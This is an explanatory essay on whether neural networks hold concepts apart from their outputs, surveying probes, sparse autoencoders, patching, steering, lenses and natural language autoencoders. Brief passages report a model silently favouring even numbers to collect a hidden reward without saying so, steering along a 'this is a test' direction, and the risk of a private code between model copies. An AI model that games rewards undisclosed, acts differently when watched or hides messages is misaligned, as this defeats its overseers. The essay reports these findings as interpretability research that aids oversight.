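# Do neural networks hold concepts separate from what they produce?

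## What would it mean for a model to hold concepts apart from what it produces?

Generative models are neural networks that produce text or images. They turn input into output through many layers of numerical activity, and researchers disagree about how to describe that activity. Some think the layers only prepare the output, while others think part of the activity represents meanings and the wording or picture comes later. A *concept layer* would be a set of internal representations of meaning that are distinct from the words or images the model produces from them. It need not be a single layer of the network.

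*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, though a person who got this right would almost certainly have thought of a spider before answering.

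The answer "8" doesn't show whether the model used the concept SPIDER. The network might go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8", because its training text contains many sentences that link them. It might form an internal pattern that stands for spiders but not use it. Or it might arrive at SPIDER first and get the number of legs from that. All three would produce the same "8", so any difference between them would be inside the network.

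### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text it computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one,

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" should get the highest probability. During training an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) so that the tokens that really come next in the training text become more probable. Chatbots then go through further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers.

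The dominant design is the transformer. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, and $u_{\ell+1}$ is what the next layer contributes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1}.$$

Part of that contribution comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". The rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. An *activation* is the set of numbers that the model computes at any one point while it processes an input.

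At the top, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the last vector (after a rescaling step) into one score $s_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

In the spider sentence, the vector at the last word, "is", starts out encoding little more than the identity of that word. By the final layer, it has to give "8" the highest score. The architecture doesn't fix what the vector must encode in the layers between, so it could encode SPIDER there.

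The training objective doesn't settle whether a model holds concepts apart from what it produces. Some people argue that since training rewards predicting tokens, that is all the model does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores later training for other purposes. But this reply gives no reason to think that the model holds the concept SPIDER.

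### Vehicle, content and expression

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside networks. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post written for them, points out that they use the word "feature" in two incompatible ways. It can mean a piece of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, or a property of the thing shown in a picture, such as fur or whiskers. The post separates these meanings with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the network that does the representing, and the *content* is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

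Besides the vehicle and the content, there is the *expression*, the particular words or image that the model produces. In the spider case, the vehicle would be some pattern in the residual stream at a middle layer, the content would be spiders, and the expression is "8". The model could have written "eight" and expressed the same content. Researchers' tools often print a word such as "spider" next to an activation, which can be misleading. That word is a label the tool adds, and the model never produced it. A vehicle with an English label need not be an English word in any interesting sense.

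Millière and Buckner find that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions for saying that a vehicle, here a pattern of activations, has the content SPIDER. The *information condition* requires that the pattern reliably carry information about spiders, so that a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off the activations) can recover it on new sentences. The *use condition* requires that the network use that information to produce its output. To test for use, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes in a way that fits the supposed content. In the spider case, replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer to "6".

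Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. In their example, a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe shows that the activation encoded PLURAL, and changing the activation to SINGULAR corrects the verb, there is decent evidence that the network misrepresented the subject rather than making an error in later processing. This still assumes an account of what the activation is *supposed* to track, which no probe can supply.

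### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a model holds concepts apart from what it produces can mean at least four things, and people easily treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

The weakest claim, *unexpressed content*, is that the network encodes something that does not appear in its output. A readout supports this claim if, on fresh inputs, it recovers something absent from the output, and ideally from the prompt too, since otherwise it may only be detecting information from the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model counted to five, while a readout of its middle layers showed "halfway" and "done", words found in neither the prompt nor the output. The claim is harder to refute than to support, because a readout that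 finds nothing may simply be a bad readout. A series of good readouts that recovered only information from the input and early versions of the upcoming token would count against it.

Content that a model doesn't express can still concern only wording. In another test, the same experimenters gave the model a passage of text and asked for the first letter of a character count. It answered "F", as in forty-six. Numbers appeared in the readout although the model never wrote one, and when the experimenters replaced the forties with sixties, the answer became "S". So the model was using the count, but paraphrasing the passage changes that count without changing the meaning.

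*Invariance* further requires one internal representation to serve many expressions of the same meaning. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening notes of a university course on these questions, more or less defines concepts this way, as the structures that stay stable when someone translates or rephrases a text. The natural test is transfer, in which researchers find a vehicle with prompts in one language and intervene on it in another. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), a Claude model answers 大 ("big"), and the readout shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping those English-labelled vectors for the ones labelled "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). If each language had its own separate vehicle for BIG, the swap should have had no effect. Invariance would be refuted if such swaps consistently had no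 effect.

Even if a model represents a concept the same way in every language, it might be impossible to change that concept by itself. *Independent control* is the claim that one can change the concept while keeping the form of expression, and change the form while keeping the concept. It would fail if, for example, replacing the pattern for a hostile message with the pattern for a friendly one also turned formal prose into slang. The Chinese example supports the first half of the claim, since the answer changed its meaning and stayed in Chinese. An experiment on Spanish passages supports it less directly. Researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.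 Evidence for the second half would be an intervention that switches the language of an answer without changing its meaning. The claim would be refuted if changing either the concept or the form always changed the other.

*Difference in kind* is the strongest claim and the hardest to define precisely. It means that a representation cannot be reduced to a tendency to produce certain outputs. Independent control is not enough to establish this. For example, a simple program could have one numbered setting for the noun, another for the language, and a table that lists a word for every pair. Noun setting 17 gives "araignée" with French and "spider" with English. An operator can change either setting without changing the other, but noun setting 17 still does nothing except choose words.

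The same suspicion applies to the Claude experiments, because their readout defines each vector by its average effect on the model's output. The "spider" vector is the direction that, across many texts, makes the token "spider" more likely now or later. But a tendency to say "spider" does not by itself explain why the model says "8", so it seems too quick to conclude that the experimenters found tendencies to speak and gave them the names of concepts.

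 [Correction: the last sentence should begin "That seems too quick, because a tendency".]

An experiment on countries provides a sharper example. The experimenters replaced the vector for France with the one for China, in exactly the same way, in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and each answer changed to the one that fits China. Over a wider set of such questions, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, so the effect is real but inconsistent. Someone who reduces concepts to output tendencies can reply that the tendency was always broader than saying "France", and includes saying "Paris" after one question and "Europe" after another. But if the tendency includes every output in every context, it includes everything a concept could do in a text-producing system, and no experiment could support a difference in kind. The claim that concepts are separate from output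 can be tested only against a narrower alternative, such as a tendency to say one word and its near neighbours. The claim gains support if a representation feeds inferences that this alternative fails to predict, and loses support if the alternative predicts everything the representation does.

### Thought and speech in humans

Psychologists have long separated meaning from wording in human speech. In Levelt's (1995) *The Ability to Speak*, a conceptualizer generates a preverbal message, and a formulator gives it a grammatical form and then a sound form. The speaker then says the resulting phonetic plan aloud. Someone who sees bees stinging a man starts with the concepts BEES, MAN and STING and their roles in the event, but no word order. The speaker can still choose "man", "guy" or "victim", and a Japanese speaker will put the verb last.

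Speech errors support this division. People say "couch" for "chair", getting the meaning wrong but the sounds right, and "bear" for "chair", getting only the sounds wrong. Italian speakers with the word for "pen" on the tip of the tongue usually still know that it is feminine. These findings separate stages of speech production, but they come from people whose language works, so they don't show whether thought could carry on without language.

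Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people can think without language. Their main evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost both words and grammar, still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. The New York Times (2024) described one such task: shown 123 and then 321, people with aphasia recognise that 654 should follow 456. Brain scans of healthy adults also show little activity in the language areas when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Conversely, people with Down or Williams syndrome can have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Neuroscientists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026),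 in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, have since extended the case to formal logic, using both scans and patients.

Brain scans can show that the language areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that these areas responded to a wordless task about events, which fits poorly with the claim that they are quiet during thought. To find out whether the task required them, the experimenters tested two people with extensive damage to those areas, neither of whom could name a single picture aloud, and concluded that it does not require the language network.

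Some researchers dispute the human evidence that thought can survive without language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports reasoning deficits alongside language deficits, though Fedorenko and colleagues expect some of this, because the brain systems lie close together and one injury can damage both. *Brain function in language and associated networks* raises an objection that is harder to answer. It studies autistic children who speak little or not at all, arguably a better test of a mind without language than an adult who lost it late, and does not find preserved thought of the ordinary kind in them. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the framing altogether and holds that language creates thoughts. The aphasia evidence is strongest for mature brains that had language first, and much weaker on whether such thought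 could have developed without it.

The useful part of the brain research for neural networks is its method. Reading activations resembles a brain scan, and changing them resembles a lesion, except that an experimenter can undo the change and try another. The double dissociation is close to what independent control requires. But a patient who cannot speak can still point at a picture or arrange cards, whereas a language model can respond only in tokens, so damage to its output also hides any concepts that survive. The brain evidence is also about separate regions, while the layers of a transformer all write to the same residual stream, so any separation between concept and expression may have to be between directions in a single vector.

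## How are concepts found and named inside a network?

To locate a concept inside a network, researchers have to find a pattern of activity, usually a direction in the space of activations, and identify what it represents. These two tasks are easy to confuse. Some methods start with a named concept and look for its pattern, while others find thousands of patterns, which researchers name later.

### Probes and control tasks

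A linear probe begins with the name. To look for part of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which someone has already marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on, records the network's activation at each word, and trains a classifier to predict the mark from the activation alone. For an activation $h$, the probe computes

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h - \bar h) + b\big),$$

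where $\bar h$ is the average activation, and training sets $W$ and $b$. Each row of $W$ is a direction, and an activation that extends far along the "noun" row gets a high score for "noun". Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, take these directions as their working definition of a concept.

High accuracy on new sentences shows less than it seems to, because the probe learns things too. Most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and need nothing from the network except the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar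 is no help with this *control task*, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The *selectivity* of the probe is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The test case was ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. A linear probe on its first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the real tags, but it let the probe predict tags that had nothing to do with grammar almost as well. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from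 the first.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This slightly overstates what selectivity shows. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task best solved by pure memorising looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported contradictory results. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. A random tag still depends on the word, so activations that encode word identity make the control task easier for any probe. Selectivity helps identify probes that memorise,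 but it can't establish that a network holds a concept.

A probe also can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Wang and colleagues get closer by measuring how sensitive a model's next-token loss is to changes along the probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control task. They followed 12 properties through the training of two small models. Sensitivity first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the properties in one model and 9 in the other. Training seems to act on these directions before a probe can read them well. But the method measures effects on the model's predictions, so it doesn't separate a concept from its effect on output.

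### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers thought to label. Reading neurons one at a time doesn't reliably get around this limit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in a great many of them.

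Three features can share a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\right).$$

When only feature 1 is present, the activation is $(1,0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Ignoring the negative values recovers only feature 1. When all three are present at equal strength, they add up to $(0,0)$ and the information is lost. So the packing works as long as few features are active at once. Neither coordinate means anything by itself, since the first goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two.

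A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second network, and in its standard form it turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes having many features active together. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the dictionary, and each activation becomes a sum of just a few of them.

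Sparse autoencoders are attractive because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. But the features they find have numbers instead of names. They are also trained to reconstruct activations, so a feature can help with reconstruction without affecting what the model does next. Their record is mixed. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of naming methods, cites negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes.

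### Patching and steering

*Activation patching* is one way to test for use. Researchers run the model on two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", and save the activations from the Polish run. They then run the French prompt again, but at one layer and one position they overwrite the activation with the saved one:

$$h_{\ell,t}(\text{French prompt}) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(\text{Polish prompt}).$$

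If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Warsaw", that activation carried information about the country that the later layers used. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is.

Patching copies the whole vector, though, including everything else that differs between the prompts. If the Polish prompt were also longer or more formal, patching would copy those differences too. The prompts therefore have to differ only in the concept, and writing such pairs is often the hard part.

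*Steering* changes one direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $v$ is often the difference between average activations with and without some property. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues computed a direction for "this is a test" by taking the activations for a prompt telling the model it was being tested and subtracting those for a matched control prompt.

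A successful intervention meets the use condition, and one without side effects is evidence for independent control. But steering shows only that the model *can* respond to a direction, and the change that steering makes might never occur in ordinary use.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* borrows a vocabulary from the model itself. It applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally scores tokens only at the top of the network, to the vector at some middle layer $\ell$:

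$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $N$ is the model's own rescaling step. This gives a ranking of tokens, roughly the answer the network would give if the remaining layers did nothing.

The result is easy to read, and getting it requires no training. However, the method assumes that the middle layers encode things in the same way as the last layer, which they may not. The Jacobian lens, the readout used in the spider experiment, corrects for this by estimating how middle layers affect later ones on average. Either lens can provide evidence of content the network doesn't express, but can only describe that content as a tendency towards a word.

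### Concepts as pairs of outputs

Linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders mostly treat a concept as a direction. Researchers call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis*, but they use the term in different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sorts several uses of the term. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the hypothesis.

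They write $\lambda(x)$ for the final vector that the model computes from a context $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the word $y$. The probability of the next word is then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto e^{\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)}.$$

A concept $W$ is anything about the output that can change by itself, and a set of word pairs that differ only in that respect specifies it. For male⇒female the pairs include (man, woman) and (king, queen). With $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for the two words of a pair, the concept has a linear representation $\bar\gamma_W$ if, for every pair,

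$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = a\,\bar\gamma_W \quad \text{for some } a > 0.$$

The direction must be the same for every pair, though the number $a$ can vary. Concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

A made-up model with two dimensions shows how this works. Let the context "Long live the" have the vector $\lambda = (1, -1)$.

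| Word | Vector $\gamma$ | Score with $\lambda = (1,-1)$ | Score with $\lambda = (1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| woman | (2, 3) | −1 | 2 |
| king | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| queen | (6, 4) | 2 | 6 |
| roi | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| reine | (5, 4) | 1 | 5 |

Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives $(1,2)$, and subtracting "king" from "queen" or "roi" from "reine" gives $(2,4)$. These differences point the same way, so $\bar\gamma_W = (1,2)$ represents male⇒female. This direction also works as a probe. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda \cdot (2,4) = -2$, so if the next word is one of the two, it is "queen" with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, about 0.12.

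To make the model output "queen" without changing the language, we can add a vector to the context vector that has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the language direction. The direction from English to French is $(-1,0)$, so $(0,1)$ fits. Adding it turns the context vector into $(1,0)$ and raises the probability of "queen" over "king" to about 0.88, while "roi" stays exactly one point behind "king". Adding $(1,2)$ instead would also make French less likely, because its dot product with the language direction is $-1$. The direction for reading gender is therefore different from the direction for changing it.

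Park and colleagues prove both results in general, and show that the reading and steering directions coincide under a suitable measure of angle. Ordinary angles won't do. One can multiply every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of its transpose, and all the probabilities stay the same. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't settle which directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and they estimate it from how word vectors vary across the vocabulary:

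$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle = \bar\gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'.$$

A reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the perpendicularity turns up practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and language pairs. For all but thing⇒part, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from single words, separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", pushing the model's internal state further along the male⇒female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually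 moved "king" out of the top five.

The pushes changed gender and left capitalisation alone, which is good evidence that the two can be controlled independently. But Park and colleagues define a concept by its outputs. They assume that the output word determines the concept's value, so "king" means male. SPIDER, in a sentence whose answer is "8", has no corresponding pair of outputs, and they leave the intermediate layers for future work. A concept defined by its outputs also can't be shown to differ in kind from a tendency to produce those outputs.

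*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes two narrower limits: no pair of words represents truthfulness, and the same pair can fit several concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, though this is still a property of the output.

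### Naming a direction by its inputs or its outputs

Suppose a feature becomes active on text about spiders and makes the tokens "eight" and "legs" more likely. A researcher could name it "spiders", after the text that activates it, or "number of legs", after the tokens it promotes. Evidence supports both names, but each suggests a different account of what the network is doing.

Most methods name a neuron or feature from the inputs that activate it. Feldhus and Kopf trace one such method to Bills and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 received the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short description of what they had in common. To score the description, a language model used it alone to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons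 scored 0.8 or better. Some of the low scores must come from superposition, since a neuron that takes part in many features has no short description. Researchers now apply the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders.

To name a direction from the output, researchers either apply the unembedding matrix to it and read off the top tokens, or steer with it and record which tokens become more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), who work on such output-centred descriptions, checked both whether a feature was more active on text that fitted its description and whether steering with it had the effect the description implied, according to Feldhus and Kopf. They tested neurons and autoencoder features in several models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. The survey lists only three groups that test names by steering, so for most published names nobody has checked whether they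 fit what the feature does.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, asked whether a model's input or output explains more of the structure in its activations. They treated concepts as curved regions, or manifolds, in activation space rather than as directions. For each layer they compressed 100,000 activations to 50 dimensions with a method that keeps neighbours together, then looked for dense clusters. A language model labelled each cluster according to whether the current token (input), the next token (output) or both best explained it. The input alone explained 93.4% of the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B and 96.3% in Qwen3-8B. Input and output together explained the rest, mostly in the late layers, and the output alone explained none in either model.

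This is some evidence against the view that the layers hold only early predictions of the next word, but it doesn't establish that there is a layer of meaning. Even a cluster of commas counts as input-oriented, and the labelling model classified 45.1% of Llama's clusters and 53.2% of Qwen's as purely syntactic. The output evidence covered only the next token, so a cluster that affects the answer three sentences later would have looked input-oriented. Typically, more than half of the activations fell outside every cluster.

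### Models that describe activations in words

In a newer family of methods, a language model writes the description directly from a single activation. An *activation oracle* takes an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. Its trainers need activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because the prompt stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording the question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confidently worded but made-up answers. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

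*Natural language autoencoders*, which the same researchers introduced, need no known answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to a few hundred words. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training them together minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained,

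$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out, a method that needs no labels can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to ask about.

The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two copies could have learned a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

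The researchers also edited descriptions to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Because the edited description contained "mouse", the steering may just have made that word more likely.

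Another of their experiments mostly avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always answered with an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers much more often. Neither word belongs in an answer that is just a number, so this result is harder to explain as a push towards a particular word. It is evidence that the model uses content it doesn't express.

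The descriptions often make false claims about the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that unsupported details increased in other models, and proposes a training signal that curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or catch a silent fabrication. Scores on all the tests improved early in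 training, but some got worse as it continued, so more training isn't a simple fix.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that generates candidate names for a concept and checks them against the activation. A token readout can show "black" when the relevant concept is a black hole. Concept Lens has the model complete such fragments using the prompt as context, which produces candidates like "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt with an instruction to keep the concept in mind while reading "The capital of France is Paris". Only the candidate varies, so any change in the activations over that sentence must come from it. This gives a direction for each candidate, and the method ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

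The method was tested on 2,400 sentences that each hint at an unnamed intermediate concept. On average across five open models, it ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of sentences, depending on which token readout supplied the fragments. Adding the right concept to the candidates by hand raised this to between 80% and 99%, so the main difficulty was proposing the right words. Another test swapped one concept's direction for another's. The new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old concept's answer dropped out in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the readout, compared with less than 2% for random directions.

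Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and "youngest person" highly for the consistent one. This is a good example of a model holding content it doesn't express, though it was picked as an illustration. The paper also acknowledges that a sentence hinting at a black hole doesn't guarantee that the model represents one.

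### Whose vocabulary?

All these names come from a vocabulary that somebody chose. A part-of-speech probe can find only the 45 tags in its training labels, and the logit lens can print only tokens. Gong and colleagues tested Template Lens, an earlier method that scores activations against a prepared list. That list had 38,400 concepts but contained only 25.7% of the ones the sentences called for, all of which had ordinary English names. If a network sorts the world in a way that English has no phrase for, a method that relies on a list of English phrases will return the nearest entry, and the readout won't show that the fit is poor.

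Free text loosens this limit but introduces the habits of the model that writes it. Gong and colleagues note that Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it, can follow familiar word associations instead of the activation. An activation oracle can base its answer on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, in short paragraphs with bold headings, and it kept that style through all the later training. The training also rewards any text that lets the reconstructor identify the right activation, whether or not the text explains anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this distinction in its title. The text also doesn't preserve 20% to 40% of the variance, which could be noise or fine detail, or could include concepts that nobody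 has a word for.

Researchers can find a pattern and intervene on it without naming it. An autoencoder feature has the same effect on the model whether it is labelled with a number or "spider". A name lets researchers predict what else the pattern will affect. If a direction really stands for ants, replacing the spider direction with it should change answers about wings or nests to suit ants, as it did for the number of legs. A label deserves more trust if it keeps leading to correct predictions about new questions than if it only summarizes the passages it came from. But someone has to think of the questions, and they will tend to ask about concepts they already have.

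## Does a model use the same internal concept in every language?

Translation is a good test of invariance because it keeps the meaning while replacing nearly all the words, as when the English "cloud" becomes the French "nuage". The main exceptions are words spelled the same in both languages, such as "animal" in English and French, which careful experimenters leave out. A paraphrase in the same language usually keeps some of the original words, so a pattern that appears for both versions may only reflect those words.

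A model that translates "cloud" as "nuage" may use one internal concept for both words, or it may hold a separate pattern for each and a learned link between them, much like paired entries in a bilingual dictionary. Its ability to translate doesn't show which is true, so finding out takes experiments on the activations.

### Moving a concept between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, experimented on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Each of their prompts listed five translated words, such as English "computer" with French "ordinateur", then gave a new word and an open quotation mark where its translation should go. In their running example, one prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They used activation patching to copy the activation at the last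 token of the first prompt into the same place in the second. They did this at one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts, and the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied activation doesn't seem to contain anything specific to the translation, since activations from a prompt with the same layout but random words and languages did no damage there either. At layer 14, for example, the copied activation already carries the instruction to answer in Italian, but not the concept BOOK. The remaining layers get the concept LEMON from the second prompt, so the model answers "limone". From about layer 16 on, the activation also carries the concept, so the patch replaces both the language and the concept.

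The middle row is direct evidence for one half of independent control, since the language of the answer changed and its meaning didn't. To test the other half, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt, replacing its activation at some layer and every layer after it. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model was very likely to give the Chinese word for "book", so the concept changed and the language stayed the same.

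Two accounts can explain all of this. In the first, the model represents the concept and the language independently, and only the last layers combine them into a word. In the second, the two are always entangled, so the model has a different version of BOOK for each language and needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages, such as one that turns the German version into the Chinese version.

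To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations across languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of a concept across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language parts. If concept and language are entangled, the average is a mixture of several different things and should work poorly for translating French into Chinese.

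Dumas and colleagues took five prompts about the same concept, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the average activation into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than when they patched from a single prompt. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from using more examples. They compare it to a majority vote, in which errors specific to one language cancel out.

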